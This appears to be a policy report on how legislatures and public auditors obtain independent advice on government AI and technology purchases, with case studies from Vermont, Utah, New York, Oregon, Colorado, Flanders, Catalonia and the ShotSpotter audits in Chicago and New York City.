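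Scott signed the extension to 2030 on May 18, 2026, as part of the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The legislature added a health care seat and an education seat, as the Council had asked. The Council had wanted cabinet secretaries to fill them, but the legislature let the medical society and the teachers' union choose the members. It also moved the power to fill the ethics seat from the governor to the social workers' association. It created no seats for small business, copyright, financial regulation or digital privacy, and left out the subcommittees.

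Raiche, the social workers' association and the state treasurer's office were all on the witness list for the bill one day in February, according to the Vermont General Assembly's *H.814 (Act 101)* (2026). The treasurer got a seat too. The Council's request was one of several that legislators were weighing.

Vermont's legislators seem to want more from the Council. It must report by January 15, 2027 on protections for brain data, generative AI in regulated professions, and health insurers' use of AI in reviewing whether treatment is necessary. A second 2026 law assigns it another report for the same month, according to PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI-only therapy and tightens data broker rules*. These questions concern private business, where the technology agency is neither the buyer nor the seller, so the Council may find it easier to be blunt about them than about the state's own software.

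That software includes ChatVT, an AI assistant for state employees that the agency built itself. In its annual report, the agency describes the AI Division's task as "overseeing and enabling the adoption" of AI and calls ChatVT its flagship service. More than 700 employees were using the assistant by December 2025, at a cost of around $1 per user. ChatVT is also one of 26 entries in the state's inventory of AI systems, which is part of the same report. So the agency that built ChatVT also writes the inventory entry on it, and a division of that agency reviews the inventory for the legislature. ChatVT may well be good value, but a legislator who asked the agency whether a commercial product would serve employees better would be asking ChatVT's developer.

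### Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy

In 2024, Utah's legislature passed SB 149, which created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy inside the Department of Commerce. That department licenses and regulates businesses and does not run the state's computers. The office studies one subject at a time in what the law calls a learning laboratory, and it can temporarily ease state rules for participating companies. Its first subject was mental health chatbots. In 2025 the legislature passed HB 452, which, among other things, requires the companies that provide these chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI.

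This is a more direct path from study to law than anything in Vermont, and the office was not judging its own purchases. However, it gets much of its information from companies that join the laboratory voluntarily, and those companies have an interest in how it later advises legislators to regulate them.

### New York's study of facial recognition in schools

Unlike the other two legislatures, New York's stopped schools from buying a technology, ordered a study, and required the results before the ban could be lifted.

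The dispute began in the Lockport City School District, which installed a 300-camera security system. It scanned the faces of people entering school buildings and compared them with a list of people barred from school property (Foss, 2023, *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings*). The New York Civil Liberties Union sued the State Education Department in 2020 for approving the system.

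The legislature passed a moratorium that year and amended it in January 2021. According to the sponsor's memo in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S893* (2021), the amendment shifted oversight of the study to the state's Office of Information Technology Services. The change was useful because the Education Department had approved Lockport's cameras and was defending that decision in court, while the technology office had no such decision to defend.

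The final law, published by the New York State Senate as *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools*, barred schools from buying or using technology that identifies people by physical traits such as faces or fingerprints, with narrow exceptions for employees. The ban would last until July 1, 2022 or until the education commissioner lifted it, whichever came later. The commissioner couldn't lift it until the technology office had published a report on 12 topics, including whether false matches differ by race, gender and age, whether the technology protects anyone, what it costs to maintain, and how to audit a vendor's data. The office had to hold public hearings and send the report to the governor and the leaders of both chambers.

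The office published it on August 7, 2023, more than a year after the ban could first have ended. Because of the "whichever occurs later" rule, the cameras stayed banned during the delay. But when a city council orders a study five weeks before a contract vote, a late report helps the vendor.

The office concluded that the risks of facial recognition in schools may outweigh the benefits. It warned of data breaches, harm to the school climate, and a possibly higher rate of false matches for people of color, women, children and other groups. It also doubted the security benefits, because cameras can't keep out a current student unless an adult has already recognized the student as a threat. K-12 Dive quotes a passage warning that reliance on technology can give staff "a false sense of security". The office saw less risk in fingerprint readers for things like lunch payments. According to Campus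 Safety's *New York Lifts Ban on Most Biometrics in Schools*, it also said that safety concerns might justify using facial recognition on visitors, and that administrative uses probably carried lower risks that each school could evaluate.

On September 27 the education commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned facial recognition in all the state's schools until further notice. Her order (New York State Education Department, 2023) went further than the study because it made no exception for visitors or administrative uses. Schools that had bought the technology with state bond money before late December 2020 had to stop using it and certify that they had stopped. Rosa let each school decide whether to use other biometric tools, so long as it considered privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and the views of parents.

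Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association told Foss that the study was "definitely incomplete" and that the gap in error rates between groups was "mostly a solved problem". He represents the sellers, but some of the evidence could easily have been out of date after two and a half years. The order attributes the error rates to studies that the office cited and mentions no test of any product. A test of Lockport's cameras could have shown whether their error rates differed between groups.

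Even if Parker is right about error rates, the order has a second basis. Rosa wrote that "little information is available" about real cases in which facial recognition had helped prevent violence, and newer software does not change that.

New York's study passes three of the four tests of independence. No seller paid for it, the legislature chose the adviser, and the law required publication. It falls short on access, since the office appears to have relied on other people's research. The study's influence is harder to judge. The Education Department approved Lockport's system and three years later banned the technology, citing the study. But the study may have mattered more as official grounds for Rosa's ban than as new information, because the legislature had already stepped in and the civil liberties union had been making the same arguments for years. One of the union's officials told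 Foss that the study "confirmed a lot of what we've been saying".

### Temporary task forces

Most legislatures that want advice on AI have tried a cheaper option, a task force that meets for a year or two and writes a report. The Kansas Health Institute (2026), a nonprofit research organization, listed 16 measures from 13 states and territories to set up such bodies. As of mid-February 2026, four had become law, six had failed and six were pending.

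The measures usually call for a mix of legislators, agency heads and outside experts, and divide the appointments between legislative leaders and the governor. Alaska's resolution instead calls for seven members, all legislators. About half the measures reserve seats for business or industry. The four that became law differ a good deal on who can vote.

| | Who votes | Business seats | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
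| Guam | 11 members, chaired by a senator, with the government's chief technology officer as vice chair | Two from the private sector, one picked by the speaker and one by the governor | 24 months after the first meeting, unless extended |
| Maryland | Legislators, officials and outside appointees | Several, including a technology trade group, e-commerce and cybersecurity | June 30, 2029 |
| Mississippi | Two legislators and five officials | Business experts may advise but can't vote | December 31, 2027 |
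| West Virginia | Officials and outside appointees, but not the two legislators | Several, including one for the AI industry | July 2027 |

In West Virginia, a representative of the AI industry can vote on the task force's recommendations, but the legislators on the task force cannot. This may not matter much for a general report on AI in schools. It matters more when the task force develops best practices for the state's own use of AI, because the industry member's employer could be selling to the state. The seat doesn't have to go to a vendor, but the institute's summary of the law includes no rule against it.

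*Legislative Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Advisory Bodies* (Rowell, 2026) reviewed the same 16 measures and found that most of the bodies would last 12 to 24 months. None could make or enforce rules. A short term can run out before the legislature creates the body. Alaska's resolution was still pending on February 13, 2026, eleven days after the task force it proposed would have expired. In Illinois, a task force on generative AI delivered its report in December 2024, and by the following spring lawmakers were considering a bill to keep the task force going, according to Government Technology's *States Weigh Legislation to Establish, Preserve AI Oversight*.

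Kansas considered a bill to create its own task force in 2026. The institute gave neutral testimony on how other states had designed theirs, but the bill died when it missed a committee deadline. The state does have an informal legislative AI task force, with members from the executive branch, universities and private companies. A representative told the committee that it is a non-voting group that builds up legislators' knowledge. Committee members asked whether the group was representative and transparent enough to be credible. The question was reasonable, since the legislature had learned about gun detection software from the company selling it.

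### Oregon's attempts at a permanent commission

Oregon started with temporary bodies. In 2024 the legislature set up a 14-member task force to define AI terms for use in legislation. The task force reported in December and expired on January 1, 2025. A separate council created by Governor Tina Kotek met nine times and delivered a plan for state agencies in February 2025. The legislature then tried twice to create a permanent body, in two bills that differed on who should control it.

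The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *HB 3592 A Staff Measure Summary* (2025) describes an amendment to a 2025 bill that would have placed an AI commission in the state Department of Justice and let the leaders of the two chambers appoint 12 of its 14 voting members. The amendment also moved the hiring of a chief AI officer from the state's chief information officer to the attorney general. The commission would have studied AI in both private business and government statewide. Legislators worried about putting it in the Justice Department and about ending up with two chief AI officers. The bill never got out of the budget committee.

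The 2026 version, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 4103*, moved the commission into Enterprise Information Services, the executive's technology office. The governor would appoint all ten voting members, eight of them from names the legislative leaders jointly recommended, and could remove them at will. No legislator would sit on the commission. The chief information officer's designee would supply its staff and resources.

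The amended bill also limited the commission to the state government's own use of AI. The commission would therefore have studied only systems that its host office helps run, using researchers who worked for that office. It was supposed to identify which state systems posed a high risk to people, and any such finding could embarrass the office. The bill did have one strong provision, which required all state agencies to give the commission the information it needed, as far as confidentiality laws allowed.

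The legislature's joint technology committee approved HB 4103 by a vote of 5 to 0 on February 20, with one member excused. According to the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *HB 4103 A Staff Measure Summary* (2026), members questioned whether the state needed a permanent commission or could rely on a standing legislative committee or another temporary group. LegiScan's *OR HB4103* (2026) shows that the bill was still in the budget committee when the session ended on March 6. Both bills left the funding amount blank and died in the committee that would have had to set it.

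### Access against independence

Defenders of technology offices can argue that nobody else knows which AI systems the state is running. Nevada is an example of a legislature without that knowledge. The state's employment department began using AI to help with appeals over unemployment benefits, and Senator Dina Neal complained that several agencies had adopted AI "without statutory action". *Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (Lyle, 2026) reports that no one had reviewed cases where the system failed. Vermont's legislators, by contrast, can read an inventory of the AI their state uses. A technology office also sees contracts and disclosures that a vendor would not send to a professor.

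This is a good argument for requiring the office to share what it knows, but a weaker one for letting it judge the systems, because a legislature can order access for someone else. Oregon's bill would have ordered access for its commission, and a failed Texas bill would have required agencies to send inventories of their automated decision systems to an advisory council. Neal says "there needs to be an audit" when agencies claim everything is fine.

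The conflict of interest also depends on the question. Vermont's agency has a stake in ChatVT but none in how insurers use AI, and New York's technology office had little to gain or lose from cameras in Lockport. A legislature could ask such an office for advice on technology the office doesn't buy, and only for records on technology it does. Two New Jersey bills in the institute's table would set up an advisory council "in, but not of" the state's technology office, which would house the council but have no control over its findings. Both bills were still pending in February 2026, so there is no evidence of whether the office would respect the council's independence.

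New York's study got furthest on the four levels of effect, because the commissioner relied on it in banning a product from schools. But the legislature had voted before the study existed, so it can't have changed that vote. Vermont's Council changed the terms of a law about itself. Oregon's task force report reached a legislative committee, which is the first level. Results in use are missing in every case. In New York they are now hard to collect, because the ban prevents schools from running the cameras and counting false matches.

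## Which legislatures employ technical analysts of their own?

Oregon's legislature twice failed to create an AI commission, but it already employs an analyst who specializes in government technology and works for lawmakers, not the governor. Nearly every state legislature has nonpartisan employees, but most legislative staff have other specialties. Bill drafters turn members' ideas into legal language, fiscal analysts estimate what programs will cost, and research offices answer questions and write reports. Nevada's Legislative Council Bureau says part of its purpose is to "free legislators from dependence upon the executive branch of state government and lobbyists".

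Azma, in *Get Involved in Science Policymaking at the State Level*, lists these offices state by state for scientists who want to work with lawmakers. She found only a few states, such as California and Connecticut, where the legislature had set up its own science advisory organization. Alabama's staff give fiscal and legal advice but no science advice, no division of Oklahoma's service bureau does general policy research, and Massachusetts has no legislative research bureau at all. Indiana places graduate students on science fellowships in its staff agency. California also has a Legislative Analyst's Office, which writes policy reports.

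Azma describes offices rather than the people in them, so her list doesn't show how many analysts have technical training. But job titles affect which questions analysts ask. A fiscal analyst looking at software that flags fraud in rent assistance will ask what it costs and which fund pays for it, but no one is assigned to check whether it is really 94 percent accurate.

### Oregon's technology committee

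Oregon's Legislative Fiscal Office employs a principal legislative IT analyst, Sean McSpaden, who explained the state's system to a Vermont House committee in April 2025. The two chairs of the legislature's budget committee appoint the head of the office, who therefore answers to the legislature (McSpaden, 2025, *Oregon IT Project Planning, Funding, and Oversight*). McSpaden also runs the Joint Committee on Information Management and Technology, which has three senators and three representatives.

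The committee oversees large technology projects for the budget committee and handles technology bills. In the 2025 session it met for 90 minutes on Fridays and had 14 measures before it, two of them on AI. McSpaden is the only staff member on his list, though the Oregon Legislature's (2025) log of one January meeting records both him and a committee assistant. At the time, the state had 71 technology projects worth more than $1 million each, with a combined budget of about $1.2 billion.

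An agency that wants a large new system has to write a business case and ask for the money in its budget request. It then has to get through four checkpoints, called stage gates, which the state's chief information officer and the fiscal office have run jointly since 2014:

1. The agency writes a business case and a high-level plan.
2. It updates the business case and does the groundwork for the project.
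3. It plans the project in detail and starts building or buying.
4. It hands the finished system over to the people who will run it.

Oregon funds IT projects in increments, and an agency needs an endorsement before it invites bids or signs a contract, according to *IT Investment Oversight (Stage Gate Model)*, a page from the state's technology office, Enterprise Information Services. The legislature's analyst can therefore question a project before there is a vendor to defend it. City councils usually can't raise questions until much later.

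Legislators also write reporting requirements into the budget. In 2023 they told the state's higher education agency to report to the technology committee on its new IT system, including its outside reviewers' findings and recommendations, according to the Oregon Legislature. In 2025 they ordered a similar report, due in January 2026, on the plan to replace the pension system's software.

McSpaden also gives members recommendations on bills. He sent them a memo, *HB 3230* (2025), on the day the committee voted to amend a bill about how agencies pay for central IT services and pass it on to the budget committee. The memo reached members before the vote, but it is unclear whether it shaped the amendment. His role on AI has been more modest. His *HB 4103 Staff Measure Summary* (2026) describes the second AI commission bill and the earlier attempts without taking a position.

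### Who hires the outside reviewers

One analyst can't inspect 71 projects, so Oregon relies on contractors. Under *Oregon Revised Statutes 276A.223*, an agency with an IT project worth more than $5 million must hire an outside company to review it from start to finish. The reviewer looks for gaps in the plans, identifies risks, and may help test the product. The state's chief information officer can waive the requirement but must report every waiver to the head of the fiscal office by the end of the year. Agencies may not split a project to get under the threshold.

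In Oregon, the agency buying a system also buys the review. According to Oregon Enterprise Information Services' *Independent Quality Management Services for Information Technology Initiatives* (2025), the agency drafts the reviewer's assignment, collects quotes from companies on a statewide contract, chooses one, and manages its work. A quality assurance unit in the state technology office approves the request for quotes and advises the selection team.

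Oregon's reviewers pass the payment test because the seller of the system doesn't pay them, and the access test because the agency must let them see documents, attend meetings and talk to the project team. They fail the choice test because the agency hires them, and a company that wants more review work from state agencies has a reason not to upset its client.

The law has a good safeguard against this. The reviewer must send every report, including preliminary drafts, to the legislature's fiscal officer and the agency at the same time, so the agency can't quietly get a draft softened before the legislature's staff see it. The agency must also fix the problems the reviewer finds or write down its business reasons for not fixing them. But the procedure requires agencies only to distribute the reports to officials, not to publish them.

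Oregon designed its review process for big computer projects that run late and over budget, and it would miss a lot of AI. Even software as expensive as Detroit's facial recognition system, at about $1 million, would need an outside review in Oregon only if the chief information officer asked for one. The reviewer also judges a project against quality standards defined for that project. If those standards don't include error rates for different groups of people, a project could pass every gate without anyone measuring those rates.

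### What the reviews changed

In May 2018, the Oregon secretary of state's office wanted money for a new voter registration system. The law on outside reviews exempts that office, so it didn't have to hire a reviewer. Seaside Signal's *State grapples with gaps in I.T. project oversight* reports that the Legislative Fiscal Office noticed the exemption when it examined the project, and asked the secretary of state to get an external review because of the project's size and risk.

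The request went to the Emergency Board, a group of legislators who can release money between sessions. Senator Betsy Johnson told the meeting she worried that people who had overseen earlier "absolute debacles" would be in charge again. The board approved the spending. The staff's advice had changed the plan, which is the second level of effect, even though the law gave the staff no rule to enforce.

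In December 2020 the Oregon Legislative Fiscal Office (2020) reported to the Emergency Board on whether the Employment Department could handle several major IT projects at once. It warned that the new paid leave program was unlikely to meet its legal deadlines and that rushing could cause overruns or even the failure of a project. But it formally recommended only that the board acknowledge receipt of the report.

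The department finished its project to modernize unemployment insurance. Oregon Enterprise Information Services' *OED UI Modernization Project SG4 Conditional Approval* records that the department had an outside reviewer from May 2019 to December 2024 and that, by its own account, the department delivered everything in the original scope. Oregon has no comparable project that went without a reviewer, so it is unclear how much the review contributed.

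### Colorado's version

Colorado also has a six-member joint technology committee. According to the Colorado General Assembly, the legislature created it in 2013 to oversee the Governor's Office of Information Technology, and uses a $500,000 threshold to separate IT projects from other budget requests. The Colorado Revised Statutes require the legislature's nonpartisan staff to review and summarize the IT requests of all state agencies and public colleges.

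Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Fiscal Year 2026-27 IT Capital Budget Request* (2025) reviews technology funding requests project by project. One entry covers a community college's request for about $3.4 million in state money over three years to replace classroom technology. The legislature's Joint Technology Committee also advises the Joint Budget Committee, which in March 2026 sent it two requests from the governor's technology office for technical review and asked for the best possible information on the spending.

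The main difference from Oregon is that Colorado's staff summarize a request for the members, while Oregon's fiscal office helps decide whether a project may move to the next stage. Colorado's committee got one staff memo from an employee with the title of research analyst, *Legislative Information Services Budget Request* (Falco, 2025). It covers a request from the legislature's own IT section, which belongs to the same staff agency that prepares the committee's analyses. Legislative staff are independent of the governor and of vendors, but they have trouble being independent when they review their own agency's requests.

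### The Flemish Parliament's institute

A few regional parliaments in Europe have set up technology assessment bodies, which study what a technology does, its possible effects, and what lawmakers could do about it. In 2012 the only two regional parliaments in the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) were those of Catalonia in Spain and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium.

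The Flemish Parliament founded its technology assessment institute by decree in July 2000. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* describes a staff of four to six researchers, a director and a communication manager under a 16-member board, split evenly between members of parliament from different parties and outside experts. Ganzevles and van Est (2012), in *TA Practices in Europe*, put the annual budget at about €1.5 million for many years and €1.3 million near the end. The parliament provided nearly all of it.

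For that money the institute ran eight to ten projects a year, on subjects such as fertility technology, nanotechnology and privacy. It usually commissioned the research from academics and sent their report to at least one outside expert for review. The review took about three weeks, and the researchers then had ten working days to respond. Together these steps could take about five weeks, which is as long as the city council in the rent-assistance example had for its entire decision. A science writer then condensed the report into a dossier of 35 to 65 pages. The institute published 23 dossiers between 2001 and 2011.

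The institute's best claim to influence is a small study of the computer game industry. Public opinion in Flanders had been hostile to games because people associated them with violence. Ganzevles and van Est credit the study with starting a debate, inside and outside parliament, that changed opinion and led Flanders to invest in incubators for game companies. The chapter containing this account, which an employee of the institute helped write, includes the caveat that such effects are hard to trace.

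The same chapter describes a project that went badly. In 2009 and 2010 the institute studied people left behind by digital services. It surveyed almost 400 local initiatives, produced 22 recommendations, and held a three-day technology festival in the parliament building. Fewer than five members of parliament attended on the second and third days, and about 10 to 15 attended a later hearing on the results. Ministers mentioned the study at a government roundtable, but it led to no resolution or follow-up questions in parliament.

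In November 2010, the Flemish Parliament's leadership set up a working group to consider the future of three of its associated institutes. The Green party's representative left the group in May 2011, complaining that it had gone straight to closing them. That October the leadership decided to shut the technology institute by the end of 2012, saying that a parliament shouldn't finance research that others could do better. The Flemish government later agreed to move the research, with much of the budget, to a technology research organization that also works for industry.

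Several explanations for the closure besides the official one are plausible. In *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues note that socialist and green politicians had pushed for technology assessment in Flanders from the start, although its practitioners presented it as neutral. They leave open whether that explains the closure. Delvenne had been campaigning for a similar institute in Wallonia, the French-speaking region, where a bill to create one ran out of time in 2014.

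Because staff feared that parliament might cut the budget or close the institute, they kept to reports and a website and avoided opinion articles and television. This made the institute less controversial, but also easier to overlook.

### Catalonia's council

Catalonia's parliament created its science and technology council, CAPCIT, in 2008, and EPTA's *Catalonia* page still lists it. Nine of its 18 members sit in parliament, including one from each party group, and the other nine represent universities and scientific institutions. The council has almost no staff of its own. One of the parliament's lawyers serves as secretary, and staff at a scientific institution write the reports it requests.

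The council has been useful on specific votes. When a citizens' petition asked parliament to ban genetically modified crops, the council commissioned three reports from different institutions before the debate and also sent them to the campaigners. But a 2013 EPTA profile lists only three subjects in the council's first years, compared with eight to ten projects a year in Flanders. According to the profile, the council sent its reports to members and left it to the institutions that wrote them to decide whether to publish.

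In May 2025 the council heard a report on AI that it had commissioned from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. Seven researchers from law, communication and engineering covered AI's effects on democracy, its regulation, and its use in parliaments (Pompeu Fabra University, *Three POLCOM-GRP researchers participate in a study on political communication and AI*, 2025). The report is public, but it is a general survey that would help a member understand an AI bill more than judge a particular product.

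CAPCIT has outlived the Flemish institute by almost 14 years, probably in part because it has so little to cut. The Flemish institute closed despite being highly visible, having its own budget line and having politicians from several parties on its board. Size doesn't guarantee safety either, since Congress closed its much larger Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. There are too few cases to establish a rule, but Oregon's arrangement looks sturdier than either of the European ones because its technology analyst works in an office that writes the analysis legislators need to pass the state budget.

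### AI tools as research staff

A legislature that can't afford an analyst can now buy software that analyzes bills. In its 2025 session, the Iowa House used Legible, an AI platform built for legislatures. McNally, in *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter from the nonpartisan POPVOX Foundation, reports that staff for both parties used it to analyze bills and track more than 2,000 of them. A "bill chat" feature let them ask questions about a document. McNally doesn't report the price or how often the answers were right, so Iowa's experience doesn't show how well the tool works.

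Many staff elsewhere already use AI without waiting for their legislature to buy it. In a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, the share of legislative staff who said they used AI rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 44 percent in 2025. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot were the most common tools. The share of offices with a formal policy on AI use rose only from 20 to 23.5 percent.

For a bill on water rights, a tool like this is a fast assistant with no stake in the outcome. A bill on AI is different, because OpenAI and Microsoft may be among the companies it would regulate. Each of the four tests then gives a different answer:

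- **Payment:** The legislature pays for the tool, so it passes on paper. But the company supplying the advice has an interest in the bill.
- **Choice:** The legislature picks the product, but the company decides how the model behaves and can change it with an update.
- **Access:** The tool can read the bill. It can't examine the license plate reader or hiring software that the bill is about, unless someone gives it test data.
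- **Publication:** Staff can publish what the tool wrote. It is less clear whether they must keep or release their questions. Washington's legislature, which is rewriting its AI policy, is trying to settle whether prompts count as public records.

The tool therefore fails as an independent adviser on AI, even if its answers are excellent. It can still do work that staff can check against public documents. Reporters at The Record found Workday's wording in bills from six states by comparing texts. Software can do that for every AI bill in the country, and a staffer can confirm a match by reading two paragraphs side by side. But if the staffer asks the tool whether the wording is good policy, nobody can check the answer that way.

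Idaho's legislative staff agency focuses its AI rules on checking the output. Its April 2026 guidance explains that language models produce text by prediction, and bars staff from using AI on a task if they can't remove confidential information from the prompt. A walkthrough covers a real assignment, summarizing a state treatment center's funding for the budget committee. "We need it to be perfect, a step above 'good,'" according to the guide. At step five, staff close ChatGPT and verify every figure by hand.

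## What do public auditors find after an AI system has been bought?

Idaho's staff can check ChatGPT's figures because they have the budget documents. A council member rarely has the records behind a vendor's figures, but a public auditor can demand those records.

Several kinds of office do this work. An inspector general looks for waste, misconduct and ineffective programs in a government's agencies. A comptroller oversees a government's finances, and many comptrollers also audit how well agencies perform. A court of audit, common in Europe, examines whether public bodies spend money lawfully and effectively, and reports to the elected assembly. Courts of audit in some countries, such as Italy and Spain, also judge cases about the handling of public money, but Dutch ones do not.

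These offices come closer than the advisers covered so far to passing all four tests of independence. Taxpayers fund them. The agency under review can't choose its auditor, since New York City's voters elect their comptroller, and Chicago's inspector general serves a fixed four-year term and can be removed early only for cause. Chicago's office also has subpoena power, the Daily Herald reported, though it can't change or end a city program. Both offices publish their reports. Their access was uneven in the audits of gunshot detection. The auditors worked mainly from police and dispatch records, and neither office tested the vendor's software.

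Auditors usually review an AI system after the purchase because they measure results, and a system has none until an agency uses it. Their best chance to influence a decision is therefore when the contract comes up for renewal.

### How gunshot detection works

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, was running in more than 100 American cities by 2021. Its maker, also called ShotSpotter, renamed itself SoundThinking in 2023.

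Sensors spread across a neighborhood pick up sudden loud noises, and software flags the ones that resemble gunfire. Sound travels about 340 meters a second, so sensors farther from a shot pick it up later. The system compares the arrival times and angles at several sensors to estimate where the noise came from. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, which is supposed to take less than a minute. Most noises don't lead to an alert. In Chicago, an analyst at a police district passed each alert to the city's emergency dispatchers, who sent officers with the same priority as a gun crime in progress.

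SoundThinking has advertised an accuracy rate of 97 percent across its customers. Edgeworth Analytics, a consulting firm the company hired, reviewed the figure. An alert counts as correct unless police tell the company it was wrong, but officers who find nothing often can't tell whether someone fired a gun and left or set off a firework.

### Chicago's inspector general

The Chicago Office of Inspector General reported in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) that the city's three-year, $33 million contract of 2018 was a piggyback contract, which relied on a competition that Louisville, Kentucky, had run.

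The office analyzed all 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, of which 4,556 were probable gun crimes. That is 10.9 percent of the alerts with a recorded outcome, or 9.1 percent of all alerts. The count was somewhat high because it included every homicide, whether or not the killer used a gun.

The office could link only 1,056 alerts, about 2 percent, to a police report of a street stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people after those alerts and found a gun in 152 cases. The true number of stops is probably higher, because officers often recorded only the last five digits of the ten-digit number that connects a stop to an alert. The office concluded that the available data did not clearly show the system's value, and that it might not be possible to say whether it was worth the money.

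The office also found that some officers cited the general frequency of ShotSpotter alerts in an area as a reason to stop or search someone, an effect that no accuracy rate would measure. They did so in ten of a sample of 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert. In one case, a man had made an obscene gesture at officers and had something heavy in his pocket. The officers cited the many alerts nearby, patted him down, and found no weapon.

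The report came out on August 24, 2021, eight months after the city extended the contract to August 2023. Some council members were surprised to learn of the extension, according to the Daily Herald. The office made no recommendations, so the council had no proposal to vote on.

### New York City's comptroller

New York's police department first contracted for ShotSpotter in 2014 and had paid $45.4 million for it by June 2023. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, covers eight months in 2022 and 2023, when police confirmed a shooting for between 8 and 20 percent of alerts. The auditors chose the months by judgment, starting with the one in which the system had performed worst under the contract, so the range is not an estimate for the whole period.

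The auditors looked most closely at June 2023, when police responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122 shootings, or 13 percent. Officers spent 426.9 hours on the other 818 alerts, assuming only one officer responded to each.

The police argued that the system's main benefit was speed. The auditors calculated that officers reached the scene of an alert in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. That gap was much smaller than the five minutes suggested by public data, which included other emergencies such as robberies. The police replied that the true gap is larger because people hesitate before calling 911, but neither side could measure that delay.

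The best evidence for the system in either city's audit is that nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so police might have missed them without it. That is one otherwise unreported shooting for about every 25 trips to alerts that police could not confirm. A council could reasonably decide that this is worth it, especially if some of the 33 shootings had victims, but the audit doesn't report how many did.

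### How 95 percent and 13 percent can both be right

The June 2023 figures also show how a company and an auditor can reach very different rates from the same alerts. Besides the 122 confirmed shootings, police classed 47 alerts as unfounded, meaning something else, such as firecrackers, made the noise. They classed the other 771 as unconfirmed because they found no evidence of a shooting.

A company that counts only known mistakes would divide 47 by 940 alerts, get an error rate of 5 percent, and advertise 95 percent accuracy. An auditor who counts only proven shootings would divide 122 by 940 and get 13 percent. Both calculations are correct, but the first treats all 771 unconfirmed alerts as gunfire and the second treats none of them that way. The true share is between 13 and 95 percent, and the police records aren't enough to determine it more precisely.

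The contract's performance target was a different measure, meant to show how often the system missed a shooting. It required a score of at least 90 percent on this formula:

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings the sensors missed + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noise)

In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, the sensors missed 25 shootings, and the review process dismissed five more. The score was 105 ÷ 135, or 78 percent, so the company failed. But the formula counts every alert as a success, even if nobody fired a gun. If the company had sent 200 more alerts that month, all of them for fireworks, the score would have been 305 ÷ 335, or 91 percent, and the company would have passed.

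If the system fell short in a borough in two months of a quarter, the company owed only a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. The system failed in Manhattan in eight months of 2022, but by early 2023 it scored above 90 percent in all five boroughs.

### New York renews

The comptroller's auditors recommended that the police not renew the contract in December 2024 without a fuller evaluation. They also recommended better performance standards and published data on confirmed shootings, missed shootings and officers' time. The police disagreed with the advice on renewal, said an evaluation was not feasible in time, and took no clear position on the other two recommendations. They agreed to keep pressing the company on its 90 percent target and to pay invoices on time. The New York City Comptroller's press release *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers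 to Locations* (2024) made the response sound harsher by saying the police had rejected three recommendations.

SoundThinking sent a 47-page reply and said the audit used the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reported. Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024), in *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*, pointed to a week in June when shootings were 50 percent higher than a year earlier. William Bratton was New York's police commissioner when the city first bought the system, and Ralph Clark is SoundThinking's chief executive. A rise in shootings is a reason to want a system that works, but it isn't evidence of how often this one is right.

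New York's City Council doesn't vote on ordinary police contracts, so the decision fell to the police department, which answers to the mayor and signed a renewal. City contracts must be registered with the comptroller, Brad Lander, and in February 2025 he sent this one back. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) explains that he did so because the deal added an optional fourth year that the original contract did not allow, and because the police had not obtained the required legal approvals. Lander also repeated his criticism of false alerts in the announcement, but his office said the audit had played no part in the decision, because the office's power over contracts covers only procedure.

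SoundThinking called the problem a technicality and said the contract had performance criteria with financial penalties. Thirteen days after the refusal, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The audit changed the terms only if those criteria now penalize false alerts as well as missed shootings. Lander could return a contract because it included an extra year that the rules didn't allow, but not because officers had been sent to hundreds of places where they found nothing.

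### Chicago switches off, then reconsiders

In February 2024, Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson announced that he would end the city's use of ShotSpotter. He called the system "walkie-talkies on a stick" and argued that it concentrated surveillance and aggressive policing in Black and Brown neighborhoods, according to Hecke (2026), in *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'*.

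His argument resembles the inspector general's finding about stops, but others had also made the case. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, had published a similar analysis of alerts three months before the inspector general's report. Cherone writes in *City Council Votes 34-14 to Endorse Effort* that the county's chief prosecutor also issued a report in February 2024, finding that the system rarely led to gun prosecutions. The police superintendent wanted to keep the system.

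So did most of the council, which voted 34 to 14 in May 2024 to give itself more say over the technology. Johnson said the measure "does nothing", according to Axios' *Chicago alders vote for greater voice on safety tech* (2024). The system was off by the end of September. The inspector general had counted gun crimes and street stops, but not how many unreported victims the alerts had helped police find. Council members were more worried about those victims, which may be why the evidence seems to have been more useful to the mayor than to the council.

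The evidence on what happened after Chicago shut down ShotSpotter is conflicting. According to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, police response times fell by 2.36 minutes in areas that had lost their sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. This is consistent with officers having spent time on alerts that led nowhere, though other changes in policing could also explain it.

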